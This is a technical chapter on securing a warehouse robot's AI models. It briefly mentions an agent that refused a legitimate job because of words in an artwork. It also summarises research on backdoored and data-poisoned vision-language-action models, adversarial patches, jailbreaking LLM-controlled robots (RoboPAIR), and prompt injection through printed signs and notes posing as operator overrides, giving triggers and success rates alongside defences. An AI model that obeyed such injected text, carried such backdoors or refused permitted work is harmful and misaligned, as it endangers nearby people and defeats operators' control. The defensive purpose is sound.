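Unitree's robots decrypt an update with a key that they calculate from a number in the file and constants built into the update program. The same key encrypts updates, so anyone who extracts the constants can unpack an official update, change it and pack it again. The file includes a hash, but an attacker can replace it because calculating a hash requires no secret. The altered update then passes the same checks as an official one. If Unitree had signed its updates, a key taken from a robot wouldn't let anyone forge an update.

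Makris's tools for unpacking and repacking updates are public. AHA! says that someone with special access to a robot could use the flaw to replace its whole operating system or plant a backdoor that survives later updates. But it knew of no publicly documented way to get a false update onto a robot without the owner's knowledge. In MITRE's *Unitree UPK files Hard-Coded Key* (2026), CISA likewise reports that a proof of concept exists and that attackers can't automate the attack.

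Sources differ on which robots have the flaw. AHA! writes that it appears to affect all of Unitree's current products, while the vulnerability entry from NIST, the US standards agency, lists only Go1 and Go2 models. The group published its advisory in late February without contacting Unitree, citing past hostility to people who report flaws, so it includes no reply or fix from the company.

### Who should be able to change a robot's software

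AHA! mentions hobbyists as well as attackers, because the same flaw lets owners modify robots they have bought. Signed updates would block both groups, and people disagree about whether that is good.

A manufacturer whose robots accept only software it has signed can tell exactly which software each robot runs. An owner who raises a robot arm's speed limit endangers colleagues and visitors who never agreed to the risk. After an accident, the manufacturer may have to show that its software wasn't to blame. A thief might also be able to use any method that lets an owner install software.

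However, manufacturers go bankrupt or stop supporting old products, and a robot that accepts only a defunct company's signature can never receive another security fix. Owners may also have to pay the manufacturer to replace a camera that a local workshop could fit in an hour. Outside researchers found the Unitree flaws by examining robots without the maker's invitation.

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing signing with secrecy. A signed update can be readable by everyone, so researchers could look for flaws without being able to forge a release. For owners who want to install their own software, the manufacturer could fit a switch inside the robot that lets them add their own key. The robot would then erase its credentials for the manufacturer's cloud and show that it was running unapproved software. The manufacturer could also leave an unlocking update with a third party, who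 would release it if support ends.

The hardest decision is whose signatures the safety controller should accept. If it accepts only the manufacturer's, an independent workshop may be unable to replace a broken laser scanner. That restriction is still easy to justify in a warehouse full of people, provided that trained workshops can get the tools they need. Restricting the robot's camera or battery to the manufacturer's own parts is much harder to justify on safety grounds.

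### Genuine models with hidden behaviour

A VLA with a valid signature can still contain a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular mug, is present. Researchers have built several for robots, and an important difference between them is how much the attacker has to control.

*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker trains the model, as an outside contractor might. The attacker first changes the part that processes images, so that a picture with the trigger produces very different internal numbers from the same picture without it. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest on ordinary examples. The rest never learns how to handle the unusual numbers, so the arm gradually drifts off course when the trigger appears.

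Tests of this attack used simulated tabletop tasks and versions of OpenVLA, an open model. Without the trigger, the backdoored models succeeded 93–100% of the time, compared with 95–98% for clean ones. With a block of pixels added to the image, or a red mug or stick in view, they succeeded at most 5% of the time. The attacker could make the robot fail but couldn't choose what it did instead.

GoBA needs less access and gives the attacker more control. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the attacker only adds false demonstrations to the training data. In these demonstrations, the arm ignores its instruction, picks up a box with a toxic-material label and puts it on the right side of the table. The false demonstrations made up 10% of the data, or about 56 for every 500 genuine ones.

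Two models trained on this poisoned data, π0 and OpenVLA, did their normal tasks about as well as before, or slightly better. When the box was in view, π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of simulated runs. OpenVLA did so in only 58.4%, but it still failed its proper task almost every time. The later paper *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) claims an efficient backdoor with only 1% of the data poisoned.

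A robot maker can adapt a large language model with a *soft prompt*, a short series of learned numbers that goes in front of each request. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) attacks the planner by poisoning only the soft prompt. The language model itself doesn't change, so its fingerprint would still match. According to Gadget, one of the researchers considers the attack practical because many robotics companies use models that somebody else has trained.

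The Binghamton team, which presented the work at the robotics conference IROS in 2026, tested seven open language models on household plans. When the request included a trigger word, the plans contained 97.3–100% of the intended harmful steps on average. Without a trigger word, the score for avoiding harmful steps was at least 99.4%. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, the team added the made-up word "herical" to a request to serve an apple, and the arm moved a toy knife toward a toy hand.

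Ordinary tests might reveal a crude backdoor, because unrelated words can also trigger it. When the team trained a model with ten trigger words chosen by hand, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With ten words chosen by an optimisation program, this fell to 2.5%. Overall task success doesn't reveal the backdoor. Average success on six simulated tasks rose slightly for all five models the team compared. Results on individual tasks changed much more, with one model's success at working on a computer falling from 96.9% to 61.5%, but ordinary retraining could also cause changes that large.

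These are laboratory attacks, mostly on open models in simulation. Al Nahian and colleagues tested no proprietary models and reported no success rate for their demonstration on a real robot arm. The results show that a supplier's model could contain a backdoor and still pass normal tests, but not how many commercial models contain one.

### Whether retraining removes the trigger

Robot makers often retrain a supplier's model on data from their own robots, but the evidence conflicts on whether this erases a backdoor. Researchers measure the backdoor with an attack score that is high when the model works normally without the trigger and fails with it. In *BadVLA*, the score was still 71–100% after retraining on other tasks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, retrained BadVLA's models on clean data, and the score averaged only 31.7% on the same group of simulated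 tasks and 36.6% on a real arm. They argue that BadVLA depends on the attacker also influencing the retraining.

The researchers then designed a backdoor to survive retraining. During normal retraining, the parts of the model that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs movements. They hid the backdoor in these more stable parts, which kept the score at 95.3% in simulation and 79.8% on a real arm doing three kinds of tabletop task. Retraining may weaken some backdoors, but a manufacturer can't rely on it to remove one designed to survive it.

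Removing a backdoor works much better if the team already knows the trigger. *TMT* (2026) describes training a copy of a backdoored model to move the same way whether or not the trigger is present. In a preliminary test against three attacks, task success with the trigger present rose from less than 1% to between 92 and 96%. But a manufacturer that receives a suspicious model won't usually know which object or word is the trigger.

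### How well detectors work

The same study compared programs that look for signs of a backdoor while the robot is working. The researchers set up most of the detectors with normal runs of three simulated tasks, then tested them on seven others. Three detectors, including the team's own, caught every BadVLA run with few false alarms.

GoBA was much harder to detect, probably because picking up a box is a normal movement and only the goal is wrong. Ten existing detectors caught between 0.3% and 42.9% of the triggered runs. The one that caught 42.9% also raised an alarm in 42.9% of normal runs, so it was no better than guessing. The researchers' own detector, TMT, caught 83.4% and raised false alarms in 8.6% of normal runs. At that rate, a fleet that does 10,000 normal jobs a day would have about 860 false alarms a day.

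Even this result depends on TMT having already confirmed an attack on a familiar task, because the component it mainly relies on for unfamiliar tasks isn't fully set up until then. Against DropVLA, an attack that makes the gripper open, TMT caught 73.6% of runs with this component and 15.2% without it. On a real arm, TMT caught every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. A simpler detector that had caught less than 1% in simulation did equally well on the arm, so that test may have been easy.

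*TrustVLA* (2026) presents a detector that finds the small part of the image that triggers the backdoor and paints over it. Fewer attacks succeeded in the paper's own tests, but in the TMT comparison the detector caught only 18% of GoBA runs and raised an alarm in 50.9% of normal ones. Painting over part of an image also can't remove a trigger that isn't in the image, such as the one in *State Backdoor* (2026), which is a particular state of the robot. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by an object and a phrase together, so a tester who tries only one might miss it.

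A detector is therefore a poor reason to accept an untrusted model. The independent safety controller still limits the arm's speed when a backdoor is active, and a plan checker such as PROTEA may catch some harmful plans. But neither will necessarily stop the arm from putting the wrong box on the wrong bench while staying within the speed limit.

### What to ask a model supplier

Since the manufacturer can't prove that a model has no backdoor, it should find out how the supplier trained the model. The supplier can provide a record that lists each training dataset, its fingerprint and who recorded the demonstrations. If somebody later finds false demonstrations in a public dataset, the manufacturer can check that day whether its VLA learned from them. A supplier that wants to keep its data secret could let an independent auditor inspect the record instead. The record would help against GoBA,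 where an outsider adds the false data, but much less against BadVLA, where a dishonest supplier could also falsify the record.

The manufacturer also needs to identify each version by a fixed fingerprint, which should cover the weights, any soft prompt, and the software that prepares the images and turns the model's output into movements. Suppliers sometimes compress a model to make it run faster. This can change the robot's movements slightly, so the compressed model should count as a new version and go through the manufacturer's tests again.

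### Models that change in the cloud

Robot 217's planner runs in the cloud. If the fleet manager gets its plans from a supplier's hosted model, the supplier can replace the model's weights without changing its name, edit its standing instructions or switch to a compressed copy. None of these changes sends an update to the robot, so its signature checks and verified start-up can't detect them. The fleet manager signs the changed planner's orders as before.

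A change like this could have a large effect. In the Google DeepMind test, the same VLA failed about twice as often with one planner as with the other. A supplier could cause a similar increase in failures overnight, without anyone at the warehouse installing anything.

The contract should name an exact version of the model and require the supplier to give notice, perhaps 60 days, before changing or withdrawing it. The old and new versions should both be available during that time so the manufacturer can compare them before switching. The supplier will probably want to fix urgent security flaws sooner, which is reasonable if it tells customers the same day.

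The manufacturer still has to trust the supplier to keep its word. The manufacturer can send the planner the same test requests every morning, but language models often answer the same request differently, so a different plan doesn't prove that the model has changed. If the manufacturer ran the model on its own servers, it would have a file that it could fingerprint and sign, but it would have to buy and maintain the computers. That could work well for robot 217, whose planner needs only four actions. A household robot that handles all kinds of requests may need a larger model that the supplier offers only through its cloud.

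## Handling images, sounds and instructions that cannot be authenticated

Unlike a model file, which the company that made it can sign, the scene in front of robot 217's camera has no maker who could sign it. The camera can sign its images, which lets the robot check that they came from that camera and that nobody altered them on the way. But a picture of a forged sign would also pass this check.

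People recognise a street sign by its shape, colour and position, and anyone with a printer can copy those. A loudspeaker playing a recording can produce almost the same sound at the microphone as a live voice. A reflection may have no sender. If somebody leans a mirror against shelf 14, the laser scanner correctly measures how far its light travelled, but the navigation software may map open floor behind the glass.

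Inputs like these can cause three separate problems:

- *False sensor readings*: the robot's measurements are wrong, as with the mirror.
- *Crafted images*: the camera works correctly, but somebody has designed a pattern that makes an AI model output the wrong movement.
- *Redirecting words*: the model reads or hears the words correctly, but they change what the robot tries to do.

### Why a model may treat a sign as an order

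In an older robot, orders arrived through one program and camera images through another, so a picture couldn't become an order. Many newer planners process both together in a single language model. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a planner first converts the request and the image into the same kind of internal numbers.

Language models can't reliably tell data from instructions, according to *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026). This makes *indirect prompt injection* possible, in which somebody puts instructions into material the model will read. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that visible text disproportionately influences how vision-language models reason about an image.

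Robot 217 still needs to read signs. It uses "Shelf 14" to work out where it is, and it has good reason to slow down when it sees "Wet floor". Whether it should heed a sign often depends on who put it there, which the camera image doesn't show.

### Cross-checking sensors

A robot can detect some false readings by predicting what each sensor should report. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the *residual*:

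r = z − h(x̂)

Here z is the reading, x̂ is the software's best estimate of the robot's position and movement, and h is the calculation that turns this estimate into an expected reading. The software raises an alarm when:

rᵀS⁻¹r > threshold

With several sensors, r is a list of residuals, and S describes how large they normally are and how they vary together. With one sensor, the left side is the squared residual divided by its normal variance.

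Suppose the navigation software predicts that the end wall is 4.00 metres away, and the scanner reads 4.30. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, the test value is 0.30² / 0.10², or 9. Ordinary errors produce a value above 6.63 only 1% of the time, so if the threshold is 6.63, the software raises an alarm. A reading of 4.20 metres produces a value of 4, which doesn't trigger the alarm.

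At ten checks a second, a 1% error rate means a false alarm every ten seconds. Raising the threshold to 25 cuts the rate to about one every two days per robot, if the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. Across 400 robots, that is still one false alarm about every seven minutes, so the team might wait for several alarms in a row before slowing a robot down.

A large residual can come from a correct reading. If a person steps in front of the wall, the scanner may suddenly detect something 1.5 metres away, and the robot must not discard that reading just because it was unexpected. The robot should react at once to any sign of a nearby obstacle, but treat the floor as clear only when its sensors agree. An attacker could then make the robot stop by faking an obstacle, but would find it harder to make it drive into somebody.

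The test also misses slow changes. Suppose somebody shifts the scanner's reading by a further 1 millimetre at each check, and the software moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reading. The residual settles at about 1 centimetre, because at that size each correction matches the next shift. Apart from noise, the test value stays at about 0.01. After one minute, the robot's position estimate is wrong by almost 60 centimetres.

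Averaging the residuals would help, but slowly. With 10 centimetres of noise, a steady 1-centimetre residual stands out clearly only after about 900 checks, which take 90 seconds. By then, the error has reached almost 90 centimetres. The team can also have the robot correct its position at a fixed point, such as a charging dock that it can connect to in only one place. An attacker would then have to move the robot off course between visits.

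Adding another sensor helps only if it has different weaknesses. A camera and a laser scanner both use light, so both may miss a clean glass door. An ultrasonic sensor would usually detect the glass, but might miss a soft curtain. Attackers can also target particular sensors. Burbano and colleagues cite research on feeding false points into the laser scanners of self-driving vehicles.

No residual test can catch a printed instruction, because every sensor reports the paper accurately.

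### Images crafted to mislead a model

An *adversarial image* is a picture that a program has adjusted step by step until a model responds to it wrongly. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) placed small patches of this kind in view of OpenVLA. They tested four groups of simulated tasks, with 500 runs per group. The model failed 23.5% of the time with no patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise and up to 100% with a crafted patch.

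The researchers then ran 100 trials on a real Universal Robots UR10e arm, and the attack succeeded in just over 43% of them. This rate was lower than in simulation, so simulation may exaggerate the danger, but the arm also moved erratically and could have hurt somebody nearby. The patches got past most of the four existing defences the researchers tested.

The effect was larger in a later physical test. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports results for two tasks on a ROKAE arm running OpenVLA-7B, with 50 trials of each task with and without the patch. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. The arm already failed often without a patch, so a team that saw only the failures might blame an unreliable model.

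Attackers don't always need access to the model's internal workings. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches, made without that access, that raised OpenVLA's failure rate to between 79.3% and 86.0% in simulation. An ordinary patch, not designed as an attack, also raised the failure rate, from 23.5% to 39.5%. Some of the risk therefore comes from any unfamiliar picture, including a new poster on the warehouse wall. In a demonstration, a real Franka arm stopped its task when the patch came into view and resumed when somebody removed it. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a small textured ball in the workspace also disrupted a real two-armed robot.

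An attacker may want the robot to do nothing. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes images that cause a VLA to stop producing movements whatever instruction it receives. In simulation, the attack worked 95.4% of the time on OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π0. Stillness helps the attack last, because an arm that doesn't move keeps the same view. Staff may also mistake the stillness for standby or a finished job. Robot 217 could raise an alarm if it has an open job but hasn't moved for 30 seconds and isn't waiting for anything.

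That attack would be harder to carry out in a warehouse. The researchers assumed full access to the model and changed the pixels of the digital image by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. An attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the model. Signing images at the camera could reveal that change, but not a patch stuck to a shelf, which the camera would record as part of the scene.

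Training can make a model less sensitive to known patches. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) report that, in simulation, their defence reduced the damage from their own attack. Such training is useful, but an attacker with a copy of the defended model can search for a new patch.

### Talking a robot past its refusals

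Spoken and typed requests have been a known problem since at least 2024. *BadRobot* (2024) tested robots controlled by language models with 277 malicious requests. It found that jailbreaks written for chatbots often produced harmful text without making a robot move, while requests designed for robots could produce harmful actions. One weakness it described was that a model's words and actions may not match. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) explains that a model may refuse a request in its reply and still output the commands to carry it out. A monitor that reads only the reply would miss those commands.

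Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, automated the search for such requests with a program called RoboPAIR. One language model writes a request, and the robot's model answers. Two more models score how harmful the answer is and whether the robot could carry it out. The program uses the scores to improve the request, for up to ten rounds.

The researchers tried seven harmful actions on each of three systems, with five trials per action:

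| System | Language model | Direct requests that worked | RoboPAIR requests that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, self-driving software shown video clips | Dolphins | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a real wheeled robot | GPT-4o | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a real robot dog | GPT-3.5 | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

These models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's robots. The more lasting problem is that harm depends on the surroundings, and a model can't refuse a harmful movement without information about what makes it harmful. "Walk forward one metre" is harmless in an empty aisle but dangerous if a person is standing there. When the Go2 refused a harmful request, the researchers repeated it with fewer details about its purpose, which worked in 34 of 35 trials.

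The Go2's language model could also switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, and the researchers got it to do so. The main protection was that the model might refuse, but the designer could have left the command off the model's list of available actions. Robot 217's planner has four permitted actions, and none of them switches off obstacle avoidance.

Voice matching would keep out some strangers, but it is weak evidence of who is speaking because a recording or an AI copy of a voice may pass. Robot 217 could accept the word "stop" from anyone and require a badge and tablet for every other instruction.

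### Words placed in the scene

Burbano and colleagues showed that an attacker can redirect a robot with a sign, without access to its software. Their method, CHAI, searches for wording and an appearance that work across many views of a scene. With GPT-4o, signs made this way succeeded on 72.8% of images in a simulated drone-landing task, 81.8% in a driving task and 92.0% in a task of finding a police car. The rates were almost the same on images not used in the search.

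Another test used a small physical car with another vehicle blocking its path. GPT-4o wrongly generated a command to proceed in 4.28% of cases without a sign, 87.76% with a printed sign on the other vehicle, and 92.50% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17.40% without a sign to 54.29% with one on the vehicle and 42.14% with one beside the route. These figures measure the commands generated from the car's camera photos, not collisions. In one example, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a crash but still recommended it, citing the sign.

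A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, and signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked. A warehouse worker might therefore walk past a malicious sign without understanding it.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested plainer notes. They photographed a real robot workspace with three coloured baskets and asked three models to plan a sorting task, but no robot arm carried out the plans. They used 20 different notes and ran 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused such a change.

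Notes that looked like ordinary labels had no effect, while those presented as coming from an operator or a safety system worked in 57–80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini. More detailed orders didn't protect the robot. When the operator spelled out the full sorting rule, the notes' success rate on Gemini rose from 21.3% to 41.2%, perhaps because there was then a rule for the notes to replace.

Samarakoon and colleagues think Qwen did better mainly because it attended less to text in the scene, so a more prominent sign might work. Their evidence is mixed, because they write that Qwen always obeyed a note when it mentioned one, but they also count explicit rejections in 20.2% of the failed attacks on it.

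A robot can keep acting on a false label after the label has left the camera's view. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers bearing object names in a simulated home. In 59 episodes where they could attribute a failure to the stickers, the attack succeeded 67.8% of the time, and the robot often delivered the wrong object. Its software stored the false name in its map, so moving away from the sticker didn't correct the error.

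The researchers had to add a text-sensitive model to the robot to run this test, because its original object detector wasn't vulnerable to printed words. This suggests a simple design in which Robot 217 identifies boxes with a detector that doesn't respond to text and reads shelf labels with a separate program.

### Keeping scene text from becoming a command

A designer can attach a *source label* to each piece of text, such as "from the operator" or "from the camera", and tell the planner to take orders only from the operator. Samarakoon and colleagues tested a simple version of this, an instruction to ignore orders in the scene. They also tried having the same model check the plan in a separate request, and covering all text before the model received the image. The table shows how often attacks still worked:

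| Protection | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore orders in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text covered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction helped a great deal, but when the operator had spelled out the sorting rule, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time. A source label is only more text in the model's input, and nothing forces the model to act on it. The same model does both checks, so the second shares the weaknesses of the first.

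Newer models won't necessarily solve this. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 language models on software tasks in 41,824 attack runs and found that greater capability didn't by itself make a model more resistant. Stricter instructions were the best single defence it tested, but their effect on ordinary work varied between models. These were software agents, so the rates may differ for robots.

Covering text worked perfectly in the sorting task, where the robot didn't need to read anything. With text covered, Robot 217 couldn't read its shelf labels and would miss genuine warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a real JetCobot arm whose GPT-4o agent ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint, then refused a legitimate job because of words in a nearby artwork. The paper's system handled both cases correctly, but two demonstrations can't show how reliable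 it is.

For a warehouse robot, ordinary code can separate instructions from observations more strictly than labelling them can. The shelf-label reader could pass on only a shelf number of one or two digits and discard everything else, so a sentence couldn't reach the planner through this route. The software can also compare the number with the map and raise an alarm if, for example, the label reads "14" where the map shows shelf 9. An attacker could still swap the labels on two shelves, but the robot would probably detect that both were in the wrong place.

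The VLA is harder to protect because it needs the whole image. Covering the words would remove a written order but not a crafted pattern. The team can at least choose the VLA's instruction from a fixed list and crop the image to the area around the box. These measures would be too restrictive for a household robot, which may have to read a recipe or a medicine label.

### Asking a person, or slowing down

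The planner could ask a person before taking an action with serious consequences, such as leaving a box somewhere that isn't in the original job. The reply should come from an authenticated tablet, because the robot can't authenticate a spoken "yes" any more than it can a spoken order.

A misled planner might ask a person a misleading question, such as whether to follow an "operator override" that is really a note on a piece of paper. An ordinary program should write the question instead, using the planned action and a photo of the scene. It could also show the planner's stated reason, because a person who reads "the sign says the blue basket is out of use" may spot the problem. In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, the models mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, although a model won't always give its real reason.

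Asking staff to confirm plans works only if the robot asks rarely, because staff may approve frequent requests without reading them, as they might with a plan checker's false alarms. The fleet manager can limit these requests to plans that neither a plan checker nor the list of approved places already settles.

When sensor readings conflict or a label doesn't match the map, robot 217 can switch to a slower mode. Slowing from 1 to 0.3 metres per second cuts its braking distance from 50 to 4.5 centimetres. The safety controller should enforce the reduced speed limit so that the planner can't override it.

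Slowing down gives people more time to react, but the robot may still deliver the wrong box. The robot also slows down only when a problem is detected, and the slow drift in the earlier example would not trigger a slowdown. An attacker may even want the delay. At the lower speed, a 20-metre aisle takes 67 seconds instead of 20, and one misleading sign could hold up every robot that passes. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in the scene that delays a robot by making its model reason for too long. The robot therefore needs a time limit on planning, after which it stops somewhere out of the way and calls for help.

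### Splitting the "surroundings" row

The original inventory had one row for everything that the robot's cameras and microphones pick up. The team should now split it, because the robot can check different things about each input:

| Input | What robot 217 can verify | What it can't verify | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance readings | That they came from its own sensor and fit its other readings | Whether both sensors have made the same mistake | Speed limit, stop zone, residual alarm |
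| Images used by the VLA | That they came from its own camera unaltered | Whether somebody designed an object to mislead the model | Independent limits on the arm, alarm for unexplained stillness |
| Written words | That a shelf number matches the map | Who put up a sign, and why | Fixed list of actions and places, questions to staff |
| Speech | That somebody has also tapped a badge | Whether a voice is live and belongs to that person | "Stop" as the only command accepted by voice alone |

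A stranger with a printed pattern may still be able to make the robot's arm swing the wrong way, so the inventory should list these inputs as constrained and monitored but only partly verified.

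## Comparing behaviour before and after a change, before release

After an update, robot 217 may pick the same box from the same shelf with a different arm movement, even though nobody has tampered with anything. Checking the signature can't detect this change, so the manufacturer has to run the new version and compare its behaviour with the old version's. Almost every update is meant to change something, so the manufacturer also has to define "unexpected" in a way that a test can apply.

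### Writing down what should change

Suppose the supplier sends version 8 of the VLA, which it has retrained to pick up boxes in glossy wrapping. Before running it, the team writes a *change statement*. Success with glossy boxes should rise from 70% to at least 85%. Several things must stay the same, within stated limits:

- Success with ordinary boxes, now 95%, falls by less than 5 percentage points.
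- The arm passes no more than 5 centimetres closer to a test dummy than before.
- The robot still refuses every overweight box.
- The navigation software, maps and safety settings keep the same fingerprints.

If anything else changes noticeably, somebody has to explain it before release. The team should write the statement before seeing the results, because good results with glossy boxes may persuade people to accept a wider arm swing.

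The limits have to allow for ordinary variation. The team can measure this by running version 7 on two days and comparing the results. If the peak force differs by 6 newtons between those days, a rise of 4 newtons in version 8 is little evidence that the behaviour changed.

The team should also compare version 8 with the last version that passed a full set of tests, not just with the previous version. If six updates in a row each bring the arm 3 centimetres closer to people, all six stay within the 5-centimetre limit, but the arm ends up 18 centimetres closer.

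### Skills lost in fine-tuning

Old skills belong in the statement because *fine-tuning* (training an existing model further on new examples) can erase them. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), Yadav, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned VLAs on about 50 to 100 demonstrations of a new task. In simulation, the longer they trained a model, the worse it became at tasks it had already learned.

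They also tested a real arm on wiping a whiteboard and putting dishes in a rack. With the usual fine-tuning methods, it succeeded 70–80% of the time in the setting where they had recorded the demonstrations. That fell to 30–50% on average when they changed the objects, positions or background. A team that tested version 8 only on the supplier's glossy boxes would probably overestimate how well it works.

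The losses can be much larger. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes models that learned ten simulated tasks one after another. When the training data contained no old examples, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of about 70 percentage points for π0 and 75 for GR00T N1.5. When the researchers mixed in 20% of the data from each earlier task, the average loss was close to zero, and with 2% it was roughly 10 to 20 points. A manufacturer should therefore ask its supplier whether the retraining included old examples, and how many.

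How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in VLAs that learned tasks in sequence through reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. But forgetting became severe when the researchers removed any one of the factors they thought had prevented it, such as starting from a large pretrained model.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that a movement test doesn't measure. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), researchers trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL only on robot data. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary questions about images didn't prevent the decline. Robot 217 doesn't need to answer questions about pictures, but a similar loss could stop it from finding a box that a worker describes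 in unfamiliar words.

Yadav and colleagues found a simple remedy, which is to average the weights of the old and fine-tuned models:

θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. When α is 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. In the changed settings, the averaged models succeeded more than 60% of the time with the dishes and nearly 80% with the whiteboard. They also did about as well as the original model on 44 other real tasks. An averaged model is still a new version, so it needs the same tests as any other.

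### Replaying recorded inputs

The easiest test to run is *replay*, in which the team feeds recorded images, joint readings and instructions to both versions and compares their outputs. (This is unrelated to the replay attacks described earlier.) No motors move, so the team can run thousands of recorded jobs overnight. Replay quickly exposes crashes, missing outputs and slow responses.

Replaying recorded inputs can mislead when the robot's own actions would have changed what it saw next. Suppose version 8 moves the gripper 1 centimetre further left than version 7 does at each of ten steps. In replay, every new image shows the arm where version 7 put it, so the measured difference never exceeds 1 centimetre. On a real robot, the arm could end up 10 centimetres off course and hit a shelf post, or version 8 might correct itself after the second step. Replay can't show either outcome.

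Replay can also make a harmless change look bad. If version 7 passes a post on the right and version 8 passes it on the left, their commands will differ for most of the movement, even if both routes are safe.

A small improvement on recorded data can accompany a large improvement on the robot. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared an early and a late version of a control policy from the same training run, using a real two-armed robot that folded towels. Between the two versions, the average squared error on recorded human demonstrations fell by only 16%, from 0.00161 to 0.00135, but success on the robot rose from 56% to 92%.

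Replay works better for software that doesn't affect its own next input. The shelf-label reader is a good candidate, because a recorded photo of a label stays the same whatever number the program reads from it.

### Simulation and how well it predicts reality

A simulator calculates the result of each movement and produces the next image from that result, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The team can also put a simulated person in the arm's path without risking an injury.

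Researchers often judge a simulator by the *correlation* between simulated and real results, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The correlation can be high even when the success rates are very different. If three models succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on a real robot, but 45%, 40% and 35% of the time in simulation, the correlation is exactly 1.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real arm, using five VLAs and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The table shows how well each simulator reproduced the real ranking of the five models after different kinds of change:

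| Simulator | Lighting and image quality | Layout | Wording of the instruction | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A simulator can be reliable for one kind of change and useless for another. VLA-Arena's ranking of the models matched the ranking from real trials exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but bore no relation to it when they changed the lighting or image quality. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each ranking has only five models and the researchers ran only five real trials for each combination of model, task and change.

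Newer simulators have done better. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built simulated scenes from short video scans of real rooms, and its results had an average correlation of 0.9 with real ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a simulator trained to predict what a robot's cameras would record. Its scores for eight models had a correlation of 0.989 with those on a real-world leaderboard, and the match improved with more trials.

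Researchers got some of the best results by fine-tuning the robot's model on a little simulator data, which raised REALM's average from 0.70 to 0.875. This helps when comparing research models, but it is awkward for a manufacturer, because the model it tests then has different weights from the one it plans to release.

A manufacturer also faces a harder comparison than most of these studies, because successive versions of a model may differ by only a few percentage points, far less than unrelated models may. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), a simulator picked the better of two models in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, but the simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%. The real 5-point difference could easily be chance, but the second model's simulated success rate was roughly double its real one.

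A new version may also do something the simulator can't reproduce accurately. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions may misrank a new version that gets into new situations or benefits from a simulation error. For instance, if simulated boxes are slightly too sticky, version 8 might appear to grip better than it does.

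A robot's movements may differ even when its success rates are similar. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot put away a bowl and a spoon in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but its movements differed between the two. *R2S-Eval* (2026) criticises existing evaluations for relying on success rates and rankings, which describe differences in behaviour poorly.

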